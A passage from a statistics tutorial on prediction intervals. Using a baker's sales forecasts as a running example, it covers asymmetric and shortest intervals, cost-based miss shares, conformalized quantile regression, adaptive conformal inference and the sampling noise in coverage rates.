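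db − da = (f(a)/f(b) − 1) × da.

If the density f(a) at the lower end is smaller than the density f(b) at the upper end, shifting the interval up while keeping its coverage fixed makes it narrower, and if f(a) is larger, shifting it down does. So for a smooth distribution with one peak, the shortest interval has equal density at its two ends.

The rule fails when the density drops abruptly to zero. Suppose customers arrive at random, on average 10 minutes apart, so the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. The baker forecasts the median wait, 6.9 minutes.

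| 80% interval | From | To | Width | Lower misses | Upper misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 1.1 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 10% | 10% |
| Symmetric around the median | −2.2 | 16.1 | 18.3 | 0% | 20% |
| Shortest | 0 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 0% | 20% |

The shortest interval starts at zero because the density is highest there and waiting times cannot be negative. The equal-tailed interval leaves out the first minute, even though it is the most likely one. The symmetric interval extends 2.2 minutes below zero, where waiting times are impossible, but is still narrower than the equal-tailed interval.

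Equal-tailed intervals are convenient because their endpoints are quantiles, meaning values with a stated share of outcomes below them. An equal-tailed interval for the logarithm of sales is therefore still equal-tailed after conversion back to loaves, but the shortest interval for the logarithm is generally not the shortest interval for sales.

### Picking the narrowest pair after seeing the errors

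The stated 80% coverage of each pair of ranks holds only if the baker chooses the ranks before looking at the errors. Choosing the interval from 94 to 112 over the one from 95 to 116 because it is narrower breaks this condition. A pair can be the narrowest because errors really are concentrated there, or because these 19 errors happened to fall close together. A baker who always takes the narrowest pair will often pick a chance cluster, and future errors need not fall there.

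The baker's choice among the three intervals can lower coverage, but not below 70%, because a new error between the 3rd and 17th past errors lies inside all three, and that stretch contains 14 of the 20 gaps. If the errors come from a uniform distribution, where every value in a range is equally likely, always taking the narrowest of the three pairs gives an average coverage of 75.6%. With exponential errors, the 1st and 17th errors are closer together than the 2nd and 18th in 90% of samples, so the baker usually makes the same choice and coverage falls only to about 79%.

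Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, found a loss of this kind on real data. They trained neural networks to estimate every quantile of an outcome, then had to choose two quantiles as the endpoints. They used 12 datasets and a 90% target. Coverage was within 2.5 percentage points of the target on nine datasets for the pair meant to leave 5% of outcomes on each side, but on only five for the narrowest pair. The average distance from the target was 2.5 points for the first pair and 3.7 for the narrowest. Neither version had a calibration step, so errors in estimating the quantiles hurt both, but they differed only in how the pair was chosen.

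To keep the full guarantee, the baker could use last year's errors to choose the miss shares and this year's to set the margins. This year's errors did not influence the choice of ranks, so the counting argument applies again, but splitting the errors makes each batch smaller. The baker could also choose the shares without using the sample, for example by considering the cost of each kind of miss.

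### Evidence that errors are lopsided

The baker's errors look skewed, but there are only 19 of them. The five largest in absolute size (7, 9, 12, 16 and 24) are all positive. If errors were symmetric around zero, that would happen in one sample out of 32, so the skew is probably real.

Small samples can produce false asymmetry. Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026), in *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares*, built intervals with a penalty on the difference between the lower and upper margins, and set the strength of the penalty from the data. In simulations with symmetric noise, the procedure sometimes chose fully asymmetric intervals. It did so less often when the sample grew from 100 to 200 observations, and when they replaced the fitted forecasting model with the true one. Some of the false asymmetry therefore came from chance and some from a biased model.

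Larger collections of forecasts show lopsided misses too. Armstrong and Collopy (2001), in *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces*, cite M-Competition results for six-year-ahead forecasts by Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing that follows a trend. About 2.5% of the actual values should have fallen beyond each 95% limit, but 33.1% fell above the upper limit and 8.8% fell below the lower one. With Brown's method, a similar technique, the figures were 28.2% and 10.5%. The competition's researchers seem to have made a mistake in widening the intervals for longer horizons, which may explain some of the excess misses, but Armstrong and Collopy argue that the conclusion about asymmetry stands. Wider symmetric intervals would not solve this problem, because an interval wide enough on the upper side would be too wide on the lower side.

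Part of the imbalance came from the scale of measurement. Economic series tend to change by percentages, while most forecasters in the competition extrapolated them by adding a fixed amount each year. When Armstrong and Collopy took logarithms of the forecasts and actual values, the errors of about 4,000 annual forecasts were fairly symmetric.

An expert who knows only what a series measures can often say which way it should move. Cement production in Turkey, for example, should grow. Armstrong and Collopy call a series "contrary" if the statistical method extrapolates a trend in the opposite direction, such as a fall in cement production. They hypothesized that the actual values of contrary series would depart from the forecast in the expert's direction.

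In a test of 671 contrary forecasts from 20 annual series, 81% of the errors went in the expected direction. The figure was 69% for forecasts one year ahead and 89% for forecasts six years ahead. When Holt's method extrapolated growing series downward, the median forecast was 20% too low.

Across all the forecasts, contrary or not, the errors were not lopsided on average. A forecaster who pooled them would therefore have calculated a roughly symmetric interval and placed it badly for the contrary series. The evidence is weaker than 671 independent forecasts would provide, since many of the forecasts overlap and they come from only 20 series. The two researchers also coded the expected directions themselves, after the events. As a check, they asked eight other people to code the 18 M-Competition series from their names alone, and the most common answer matched theirs on 13.

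Errors that go the same way 81% of the time are mainly a sign of bias, like the baker's errors after the school opened. The natural remedy is a better point forecast, but that is hard to find. When Armstrong and Collopy replaced Holt's forecast with the last observed value for the 225 contrary forecasts from the M-Competition, the errors became only slightly more symmetric. They suggest also shifting the interval in the direction the expert expects, by about 20% for contrary growth series. In one example, French car production, this shift would have brought every actual value inside the limits. However, they chose the 20% after seeing the errors and did not test its effect on coverage in general.

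People who draw intervals by judgement also place them off-centre. In *The asymmetry of judgemental confidence intervals in time series forecasting* (2001), participants' intervals were generally not centred on their forecasts, and many were grossly asymmetric. This is weak evidence about the errors themselves, because the direction and size of the asymmetry depended largely on where the forecast lay relative to the last value in the series. Participants may have been reacting to that value rather than to any skew in past errors.

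### Are asymmetric intervals narrower?

Papers disagree about whether asymmetric intervals are narrower than symmetric ones, mostly because they compare different methods. "Asymmetric" can describe a method that minimises width, which should give narrower intervals, or one that balances the misses between the two sides, which may give wider ones. For example, the baker's equal-tailed interval, which balances the misses, is 21 loaves wide, while the symmetric one is 18.

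In the clearest test of balancing, Cuonzo and Deliu simulated 500 series of 3,000 observations from each of several distributions and forecast them with a simple model in which each value depends on the previous one. The target was 90% coverage, with 5% of observations missed on each side. The table shows their results for independent observations from a distribution with a long lower tail, the opposite skew to the baker's.

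| Interval | Coverage | Lower misses | Upper misses | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 3.021 |
| Symmetric, from absolute errors | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 2.286 |
| Separate ranks on each side | 91.1% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.633 |

The symmetric interval meets the 90% target and is the narrowest, but all its misses fall below the lower endpoint, at almost twice the 5% rate allowed on each side. Choosing the endpoints by separate ranks brings both sides under 5% but makes the interval 15% wider. To reduce the lower misses, the lower endpoint must move into the long tail, where outcomes are sparse and each extra point of coverage adds a lot of width. The upper endpoint can move in, but this saves little width because the distribution ends steeply there. For the waiting times, the equal-tailed interval is also wider, at 22.0 minutes compared with 18.3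 for the symmetric one.

However, the separately calibrated interval is 13% narrower than the one from the textbook formula. A claim that asymmetric intervals are narrower or wider is hard to interpret without knowing which interval they replaced.

Cuonzo and Deliu relate the extra width to their theorem, which allows separately calibrated intervals to cover more than their target. That seems a minor cause, because the same theorem applies to their simulations with normal data, where separate ranks added only 0.5% to the width. The possible excess coverage is also small when a forecaster ranks signed errors. In *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit of 2/(n + 1) for n calibration errors without ties, which is 2 percentage points for 99 errors.

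One method in the simulation starts from estimated 5% and 95% quantiles and corrects each using past errors. In the usual version, neither correction can be negative, so the endpoints can move outward but never inward, which made some intervals unnecessarily wide. On the skewed data, its intervals averaged 3.356 in width, with no upper misses. Allowing negative corrections reduced the average width to 2.740.

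Allain and colleagues also compared two kinds of calibration on 12 real datasets, with a 90% coverage target. A model first learned unequal margins from other data. Calibration then corrected the endpoints, either by one shared amount or by a separate amount for each side. Separate corrections gave the wider interval in 69% of cases, and their intervals were 1.5% wider on average over all cases. They were wider 95% of the time on the MPG data, which covers the fuel consumption of cars, but only 40% of the time on the Miami housing data.

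Separate corrections did not improve local coverage, either. Among groups of 100 similar cases, the worst coverage on each side was about 3.2 percentage points from that side's 95% target with either kind of correction. Both versions were asymmetric from the start, so the experiment does not compare symmetric intervals with asymmetric ones, and there was perhaps little imbalance left to correct. It also measures local coverage, whereas separate corrections guarantee the average share of misses on each side over all cases.

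Evidence for narrower intervals comes mainly from methods designed to produce them. Pouplin and colleagues train a neural network to produce two endpoints directly, without deciding in advance which quantiles they should be. The training formula uses the product (y − p)(y − q), where y is the actual value and p and q are the endpoints. This product is negative when y lies between the endpoints and positive when it lies outside. The formula weights the two cases so that the interval reaches its target coverage, and a penalty on the squared width pushes the network toward narrow intervals. The penalty also lowers coverage by a known amount, so they raise the target to compensate.

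On simulated skewed noise with an 80% target, these intervals had an average width of 1.50, compared with 1.61 for equal-tailed intervals from quantile estimates, and both covered about 80% of outcomes. Without the width penalty, the average width was 1.72, so allowing unequal miss shares did not help on its own. On symmetric noise, all three versions had a width of 0.26, as expected. The advantage on real data was small, with the new method narrowest or tied for narrowest on nine of the 12 datasets and the equal-tailed method on eight.

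Ranking signed errors, with no attempt to minimise width, clearly gives a narrower interval than the symmetric method only when the forecast is biased. After the school opened, the baker's interval from ranked signed errors stayed 21 loaves wide, while the symmetric one went from 18 loaves to 34. Das and colleagues derive a general version of this result for large samples. The model's estimation error lengthens both kinds of interval. The main increase depends on how much that error varies from case to case and, for symmetric intervals only, on the square of the average error, even when the noise itself is symmetric.

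### When one kind of miss costs more

Cost is a better reason than width for choosing unequal miss shares. Suppose the baker uses the interval to plan production. Staff fully bake the number of loaves at the lower endpoint, then part-bake enough to reach the upper endpoint. They can finish the part-baked loaves to order or freeze them. Each part-baked loaf costs €0.15 in extra work, each unsold baked loaf costs €1, and each customer turned away costs €3.

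Raising the upper endpoint by one loaf costs €0.15 and saves €3 whenever sales exceed it, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance of an upper miss is above 0.15/3, or 5%. Lowering the lower endpoint by one loaf also costs €0.15 but saves €1 whenever sales are below it, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a lower miss is above 15%. The right miss shares are therefore 15% below and 5% above, and the right interval is 96 to 124, the widest of the four. If the €1 and €3 were swapped, the right interval would be 94 to 112.

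In general, if each unit of width costs w and each unit by which the actual value misses the interval costs c− below and c+ above, the best shares are

α− = w/c− and α+ = w/c+.

These formulas also determine the target coverage. If a part-baked loaf cost €0.30, the shares would be 30% and 10%, so the best target would be only 60%.

The answer changes if every miss carries the same penalty regardless of its size, as with a fixed fine for breaking a delivery contract. Extending an endpoint is then worthwhile as long as the fine times the density at that endpoint is more than w. With equal fines on both sides, the densities at the two endpoints should be equal, which gives the shortest interval. With unequal fines, the density should be lower at the end with the larger fine, so that endpoint lies further out. Equal-tailed intervals are right when the penalty grows with the size of the miss at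 the same rate on both sides.

Cuonzo and Deliu give two examples. An investor cares far more about extreme losses than about unexpectedly large gains. Doctors monitoring patients with high blood pressure after surgery need to guard mainly against dangerous spikes, though very low pressure is also harmful. In both cases, a smaller share of the misses should fall on the more dangerous side.

In their own tests, however, they divide the misses equally. In one, they made 80% intervals for the daily returns of three US funds, one of which tracks the S&P 500 share index, with a target of 10% misses on each side. Because markets change, they adjusted the two miss shares separately each day, widening the margin on a side after a miss there and narrowing it slightly after a day without one. Intervals calibrated for both sides together had too many lower misses and too few upper ones, as did the forecasts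 of a standard volatility model. Separate calibration came closest to the 10% target on the lower side. This supports controlling each side separately, but the test did not include unequal shares.

Taking costs into account can make the margin narrower on the expensive side. *Optimal forecast intervals under asymmetric loss* (2007) proposes a different criterion, minimising the expected loss from the forecast over the outcomes inside the interval. For a given coverage, the forecast must then be equally costly at both endpoints. Suppose the baker has no part-baked loaves and bakes the number forecast. With costs of €1 and €3, the best number is about 107, because sales exceed it a quarter of the time. The interval then runs from 94 to about 111, and an actual value at either end would cost the baker €13. This interval contains the outcomes for which baking 107 loaves costs least. It does not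 protect the baker from running out, so it would be a poor guide to how many part-baked loaves to prepare.

Very small miss shares also need a lot of data. An upper share of 1% requires at least 99 past errors, and with only 99, the largest one determines the upper endpoint.

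## Choosing the width

### The width multiplier

The baker's margins of 5 and 16 loaves determine both the balance of the interval and its width. The baker can change the width and keep the balance by multiplying both margins by the same number k, the width multiplier. The interval then runs from f − k × L to f + k × U, and the upper margin stays 3.2 times the lower one.

The table applies five multipliers to the 20 test errors. An error exactly on an endpoint counts as inside.

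| Width multiplier | Errors at the endpoints | Width | Test errors inside | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 and +8 | 10.5 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.75 | −3.75 and +12 | 15.75 | 13 | 65% |
| 1 | −5 and +16 | 21 | 18 | 90% |
| 1.25 | −6.25 and +20 | 26.25 | 19 | 95% |
| 1.5 | −7.5 and +24 | 31.5 | 20 | 100% |

Plotting the coverage rate against the width gives the coverage-width curve, which tends to flatten as the interval widens. The first 10.5 loaves of width contain ten errors, while the last 10.5, from a width of 21 to 31.5, add only two, −7 and +19. The step from 0.75 to 1 adds five errors, which looks like an exception, but two of them, −5 and +16, lie exactly on the new endpoints. With only 20 errors, the curve is bound to be jagged.

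A smoother curve would flatten steadily, because an extra loaf of width gains coverage equal to the density at the place where it is added. The margins keep their ratio, so 5/21 of each extra loaf goes to the lower end and 16/21 to the upper end:

coverage gained per loaf = (5/21) × density at the lower endpoint + (16/21) × density at the upper endpoint.

Forecast errors usually cluster near zero, so the density at each endpoint falls as the interval widens. Suppose the baker's upper errors thin out like an exponential distribution with a mean of 9 loaves, about the average of the positive calibration errors. Raising the upper endpoint by 6.2 loaves then cuts the upper misses from 10% to 5%. Raising it by another 6.2 loaves cuts them from 5% to 2.5%, half as large a reduction.

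Judging intervals by coverage alone gives no reason to keep them narrow. Lam and Zhang (2022), in *Prediction Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling*, note that a sufficiently wide interval can cover any outcome, so they look for the smallest average width that still reaches the target coverage.

### Searching for a multiplier

Suppose the baker uses the 20 test errors to find the narrowest interval with 80% coverage, so they no longer serve as a test. Coverage never falls as the multiplier grows, so the baker can search by bisection, halving the range of possible values at each step. The search starts between 0 and 2. A multiplier of 1 covers 90%, which is too much, while 0.5 covers 50% and 0.75 covers 65%, which are both too little. The next midpoint, 0.875, gives an interval from −4.4 to +14, which contains 16 of the 20 errors. This interval is 18.4 loaves wide, compared with 21 at a multiplier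 of 1.

Toxicologists use a similar search when they check whether the untreated animals in a new study look like those in earlier ones. In *Prediction intervals for overdispersed multinomial data with application to historical controls*, Budig, Schaarschmidt and Menssen (2026) predict how many animals will fall into each of several categories, such as alive, malformed or dead. There are often too few earlier studies to rank their errors, so Budig and colleagues fit a model and use it to simulate many histories, each followed by a new study. They recalculate the forecast and its standard error for each simulated history. A bisection search then finds the number of standard errors at which the required share of simulated new studies falls inside the intervals in every category, within a preset tolerance. With many simulated studies, the coverage rate can change in smaller steps than the 5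 percentage points possible with the baker's 20 errors.

For skewed data, they search separately for the lower and upper multipliers, aiming for a share α/2 of outcomes to fall outside the interval on each side. They then use the same pair of multipliers for all categories. This works if the errors are skewed in the same direction in every category, but less well when one category contains nearly all the animals and others are rare, because the errors can then be skewed in opposite directions. In their simulations, calibrating each category separately generally brought coverage closer to the target and balanced the misses more evenly between the two sides.

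If the baker searches each side separately, with a target of 10% misses on each, the multipliers are 0.8 below and 0.875 above. This narrows the interval by less than half a loaf compared with the single multiplier, because the margins were already unequal.

Pairs of multipliers also appear in forecasts of whole curves. *Functional time series forecasting with dynamic updating* (Shang, 2016) forecasts the daily curve of particulate pollution in Graz, Austria, from 182 days of half-hourly measurements. The band extends below and above the forecast by a lower and an upper multiple of the standard deviation of past errors at that time of day. Shang looks for multipliers that keep the target share of past error curves inside the band all day. He writes that forecasters typically set the two multipliers equal, which leaves one number to search for but makes the band symmetric.

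Using the same margin on both sides of an estimate can make the interval too short on one side. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many records match a query. Its first version widened every estimate by the same margin on both sides, and on customers whose data was not used for calibration, the intervals covered fewer true counts than they should have. Almost all the misses were overestimates, with the true count below the lower endpoint. For each past estimate, the developers then calculated the smallest widening on each side that would have reached the true count. Margins based on these amounts raised coverage from 85.5% to 92.0% and reduced the median width. The new margins also varied with the size of the estimate, so separating the two sides may not explain the whole gain.

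### Why the first width that passes is too narrow

With a multiplier of 0.875, the baker's interval covers 80% of the 20 errors because the baker searched until it did. Its coverage of future errors is probably lower. Each error has a smallest multiplier that brings it inside the interval. For an error of −4 it is 4/5, or 0.8, and for an error of +14 it is 14/16, or 0.875. The search picks the 16th smallest of these 20 multipliers. If the errors are exchangeable, the next error's multiplier is equally likely to take any of 21 ranks, so the interval covers the next error with probability 16/21, or 76%.

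*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives the general formula for this kind of search. With n errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the true coverage is n(1 − α), rounded up, divided by n + 1. For 200 errors and an 80% target, it is 160/201, or 79.6%. The average shortfall soon becomes small as n grows.

Taking the 17th number instead of the 16th corrects the average coverage, since 17/21 is 81%. Lam and Zhang distinguish this average over possible samples from the coverage of one particular interval with fixed endpoints, and regard a guarantee for the particular interval as stronger. The table shows both kinds of coverage for the baker, ignoring ties and assuming independent errors.

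| Number chosen, out of 20 | Multiplier | Width | Average true coverage | Chance that this interval's true coverage is at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th smallest | 0.875 | 18.4 | 76% | 37% |
| 17th smallest | 1 | 21 | 81% | 59% |
| 19th smallest | 1.19 | 24.9 | 90% | 93% |

The last column comes from the binomial distribution. The k-th smallest number gives at least 80% coverage exactly when fewer than k of the 20 errors fall inside the interval whose true coverage is 80%. To be about 90% sure of reaching the target, the baker needs an interval that contains 19 of the 20 errors, which is 6.6 loaves wider than the first one that passed. Larger samples reduce the extra width needed. According to *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026), about 475 calibration cases keep the true coverage within one percentage point of a 95% target, at one standard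 deviation.

The problem gets worse when a forecaster picks the narrowest of many different intervals, as with the baker's three ranked pairs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression*, therefore add a safety margin to the coverage an interval must show on the validation data, the errors used to choose among the candidates:

required coverage rate = 1 − α + q × √(p(1 − p)/n),

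where p is the candidate's own coverage rate on the n validation cases. The number q depends on how sure the forecaster wants to be and how many candidates there are. For one candidate and 90% confidence it is 1.28. With 1,000 validation cases and a 95% target, the candidate must then cover at least 959 of them. For ten unrelated candidates q would be 2.31 and the requirement 964. Candidates usually resemble each other, which lowers q.

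Chen and colleagues tested the rule with neural networks on three simulated and five real data sets. They repeated each experiment many times, aiming for the chosen interval to reach 95% coverage on new data in 90% of the repetitions. Picking the narrowest interval that passed without a safety margin missed this goal on all eight data sets. With two versions of the margin, the chosen interval reached 95% coverage 1.4 and 1.7 times as often, on average. One version met the 90% goal on every data set, while the other seemed to miss it on some of the real ones.

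*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) treats the choice as a series of statistical tests. A candidate scaling passes if its test shows that coverage is not below the target by more than a small tolerance, and the tests become stricter as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the baker tests the five multipliers from the first table this way, with no tolerance and a total risk of 10%. The simplest correction allows each test a risk of 2%. An interval with exactly 80% coverage would contain all 20 errors with probability 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, and at least 19 with probability 6.9%, so a multiplier passes only if its interval contains all 20. Only the multiplier 1.5 passes, with a width of 31.5 loaves. If no candidate passes, the method gives no interval. The paper presents this as deliberate, since it can be a sign that conditions have changed too much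 and the model needs retraining.

Tuning the multiplier on only 20 errors would make the baker's interval either probably too narrow or much wider than before, and would leave no errors to check the result. The baker therefore keeps the multiplier at 1 and the margins at 5 and 16, so the 20 test errors remain a fair test.

### Widths that vary from case to case

So far every day has had the same margins. Now suppose half the baker's days are quiet and half are busy. Errors are equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to +7 on quiet days, and anywhere from −9 to +21 on busy days. The baker can use one interval for all days or a separate one for each kind of day.

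| Errors at the endpoints | Average width | Coverage, quiet days | Coverage, busy days | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 and +13 every day | 18 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| −2 and +6 on quiet days, −6 and +18 on busy days | 16 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The overall coverage is the same, but the separate intervals are 2 loaves narrower on average. The single interval is too wide on quiet days, when it extends beyond any possible error, and too narrow on busy days.

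Varying the width does not always reduce the average width. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 4 loaves on six days of the week and 12 on Sundays. Separate 80% intervals for Sundays and the other days have an average width of 13.2 loaves. One fixed interval of 12.1 loaves also covers 80% of all days, but it covers 87% of ordinary days and only 39% of Sundays. A fixed interval can be narrower on average because it covers the hard cases less often, so similar coverage across days is often a better reason for varying the width than a lower average.

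Cases rarely come in two labelled groups. The forecaster can instead train a second model to predict the spread of the errors in each case. The forecaster divides each calibration error by its predicted spread, ranks the results, and chooses the margins from them. Multiplying these margins by the new case's predicted spread gives its interval, so the predicted spread acts as a width multiplier that changes from case to case. In the example, the spread could be 1 on quiet days and 3 on busy ones. The divided errors then range from −3 to +7 on both kinds of day, the margins are 2 and 6, and multiplying them by the spread gives the separate intervals in the table.

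Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out two weaknesses of this method. If the true spread is the same in every case, estimating it only adds noise and makes the intervals wider than fixed ones. More fundamentally, the spread model learns from errors on the fitting data, which are artificially small and a poor guide to which cases are hard.

Their alternative, conformalized quantile regression, skips the point forecast and has three steps for a 90% target:

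1. Fit a model that estimates two quantiles of the outcome for each case, for example the 5% and 95% quantiles. To estimate the 95% quantile, the training penalises each unit by which the actual value exceeds the estimate 19 times as heavily as each unit by which it falls short.
2. For each calibration case, measure how far the actual value lies outside the two estimates. For a value inside them, take the distance to the nearer endpoint and give it a minus sign.
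3. With n calibration cases, take the distance ranked 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and move both endpoints outward by that amount. If it is negative, they move inward.

If the data are exchangeable, the usual counting argument applies to the ranked distances, so coverage is at least 90% even if the quantile estimates are poor. If no distances are tied, coverage is also at most 90% plus 1/(n + 1).

Romano and colleagues compared the three methods on 11 real data sets with 20 random splits each. They divided the outcomes by their average absolute value, so the widths below have no units. All six versions covered between 89.9% and 90.4% of test cases.

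| Method | Average width, random forests | Average width, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Same margin for every case | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Errors divided by a predicted spread | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.41 | 1.40 |

Quantile regression beat both other methods on ten of the eleven data sets. Its calibration step is also necessary, because the neural network's quantile estimates covered only 88.5% of cases without it. The raw estimates from random forests covered 92.6% and had an average width of 2.23, so calibration helped mostly by moving the endpoints inward.

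Romano and colleagues also adjusted which quantiles their random forests estimated, to make the intervals as short as possible. They used only the fitting data for this, so the coverage guarantee still holds, as it does when the baker chooses miss shares from last year's errors.

The correction in step 3 moves both endpoints by the same amount and doesn't control how the misses are split between the two sides. Correcting each side separately guarantees the share of misses on each side, but it made the intervals 13% wider with neural networks and 11% wider with random forests. The increase was much smaller in Allain and colleagues' comparison, so it depends on the data and the models. None of these methods guarantees the target coverage on hard cases alone.

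### Adjusting the width over time

If conditions change after calibration, the forecaster can also let the misses themselves set the width. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the forecaster keeps a running miss target αₜ and uses it in place of α to choose the ranks of the past errors. After each outcome the target changes by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With a 10% miss target and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers the running target by 0.0045, which makes the next interval wider, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

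A larger step reacts faster but makes the widths fluctuate more. According to the theory in the 2021 paper, the best step is proportional to the square root of the speed at which the correct target drifts, but nobody knows that speed in advance. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept the widths fairly stable and still followed visible changes.

They tested the method on the volatility of 12 US stocks, measured by squared daily returns, and calculated coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. The adaptive intervals did well on all 12. Fixed targets clearly failed on the four stocks they show in detail, while adaptive coverage stayed within the range that random misses at a 10% rate would produce. For Fannie Mae, the intervals with a fixed target failed to cover the volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. A bad month can still be hard to see in a two-year window, because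 misses on all 21 trading days of the month would lower coverage by only about 4 points.

A single running target also widens both sides after any miss, so an upper miss would increase the baker's lower margin too, even without evidence that it was too small. The separate daily adjustment that Cuonzo and Deliu used for fund returns avoids this by giving each side its own running target. The baker's shares are 10% on each side, so the steps are again 0.0045 and 0.0005. If the baker keeps the same 19 calibration errors and has an upper miss, the upper target drops to 9.55%. This moves the upper endpoint from the 18th error to the 19th and raises the upper margin from 16 to 24. The upper margin returns to 16 after nine days without an upper miss, while the lower margin stays at 5 throughout. The margin can only move in large jumps because there are so few calibration errors.

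Cuonzo and Deliu also ran their skewed simulation with series in which each value was 0.9 times the previous one plus a shock. Separate updating again balanced the misses but made the intervals slightly wider.

Lin and Lin, in *Asymmetric and Self-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Time-Series Forecasting with Distribution Shift*, also model the two sides separately, after finding that symmetric intervals for stock volatility included impossible negative values. After an upper miss, the lower margin should grow if errors are becoming larger in general, but not if they have only shifted upward for a while. Their algorithm learns by trial and error which step to take on each side, including steps in the opposite direction. Their long-run guarantee depends on the algorithm settling on the best step.

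For separate running targets with a fixed step, Cuonzo and Deliu prove a bound that needs no assumption about the data. After N forecasts, the miss rate on each side differs from its target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (N × γ),

where α₁ is the running target at the start for that side. Gibbs and Candès had proved the same bound for a single target, and the argument is short. If the running target falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite, a miss is impossible, and the target must rise again. Something similar happens above 1, where every outcome is a miss. The running target therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But it equals its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the differences between target and outcome, so that sum can never become large, and dividing it by N gives the bound.

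For the baker's 10% target on each side, the bound is 181/N. After a year of daily forecasts it is almost 50 percentage points, so the upper miss rate could be as high as 60%. The baker would need 18,100 forecasts, or about 50 years, to reduce the bound to one point. A step ten times larger would shorten this to about five years, but the margins would be much less stable. The bound on the two sides' combined miss rate is twice as large, at 362/N.

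Waiting for outcomes slows the adjustment further. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that when outcomes arrive τ steps after the forecast, the running target splits into τ separate sequences that update in turn. For a baker who forecasts a week ahead, Monday's misses would affect only the next Monday's interval, and each sequence would receive one update a week. In the paper's simulations where each error resembled the ones before it, performance depended strongly on the length of the delay relative to how long that resemblance lasted.

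The bound does not guarantee the miss rate in any given month, even when the long-run rate is right. Suppose a rival bakery closes, and for 30 days sales exceed every finite upper endpoint. If the baker still uses the original 19 calibration errors, the first 12 days are all upper misses. The upper target has then fallen to 4.6%, and 19 errors are too few to give a finite margin at that target, so the upper margin becomes infinite. After eight days of hits, the target is back at 5% and the margin is finite again, so the next day is another upper miss. Over the month, 13 of the 30 days are upper misses, and on the other 17 the upper endpoint is infinite. This is still consistent with a long-run upper miss rate of 10%.

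Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, discuss a related criticism from Bastani and colleagues. An adaptive method can reach the right average coverage merely by correcting its past mistakes, with intervals that are alternately too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès's revised method runs several copies with different step sizes at once and favours those that have done best recently. Its guarantee applies to every stretch of a chosen length, but weakens as conditions change faster within that stretch.

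## What a coverage rate can show

The baker's interval contains 18 of the 20 test errors, counting the two that lie exactly on its endpoints. That is a coverage rate of 90%, against a target of 80%. But 20 errors are too few to conclude that the interval is too wide.

### How far luck can move the rate

Suppose an interval has true coverage c and the n test errors are independent. The number of errors inside then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability c. The coverage rate equals c on average, and its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the rate and c, is

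√(c(1 − c)/n).

For an 80% interval and 20 errors, the standard error of the coverage rate is 8.9 percentage points, so the baker's 10-point surplus is unremarkable. A perfect 80% interval would contain at least 18 of 20 errors, as the baker's did, about 21% of the time (13.7% for exactly 18, 5.8% for 19 and 1.2% for all 20).

For a result of 18 out of 20, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 68% to 99%. The baker's interval could be much too wide, or its true coverage could be well below 80%, with a high count this month by chance.

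Larger samples help slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n.

| Test cases | Standard error at 80% | Standard error at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 900 | 1.3 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,600 | 1.0 point | 0.75 points |

To get a standard error of one percentage point at 90% coverage, we need 0.09/n = 0.01², which gives n = 900. At 99% coverage, 99 cases give the same standard error, but that error is as large as the miss rate itself.

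### Rules for passing or failing a method

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, say the coverage rate should ideally be very close to the target or marginally above it, and they read a lower rate as a sign of overconfidence. This is a sensible goal for the true coverage, but a poor test of the coverage rate in a single sample.

Suppose a reviewer has 100 test cases and passes a method for making 90% intervals only if at least 90 of the cases fall inside their intervals. A method with a true coverage of exactly 90% fails this test 42% of the time. With 1,000 cases and the same 90% threshold, it fails 47% of the time, because the observed rate varies around 90% and is below it almost half the time. A method with a true coverage of 85% passes the 100-case test about 10% of the time.

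The rule also gives forecasters a reason to make their intervals too wide. To pass 95% of the time on 100 cases, a method needs a true coverage of about 94%.

The reviewer could lower the pass mark to 85 of the 100 cases inside their intervals. A method with 90% coverage then fails only 4% of the time, but one with 85% coverage passes 57% of the time. No pass mark reliably separates the two on 100 cases. To fail the 85% method nine times out of ten and the 90% method only one time in twenty, the reviewer needs about 360 cases.

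### The calibration sample adds its own noise

So far we have treated the interval as fixed, but the 80% from the counting argument is an average over all the batches of 19 past errors the baker might have had. We now ask how far the true coverage of one interval can be from 80%.

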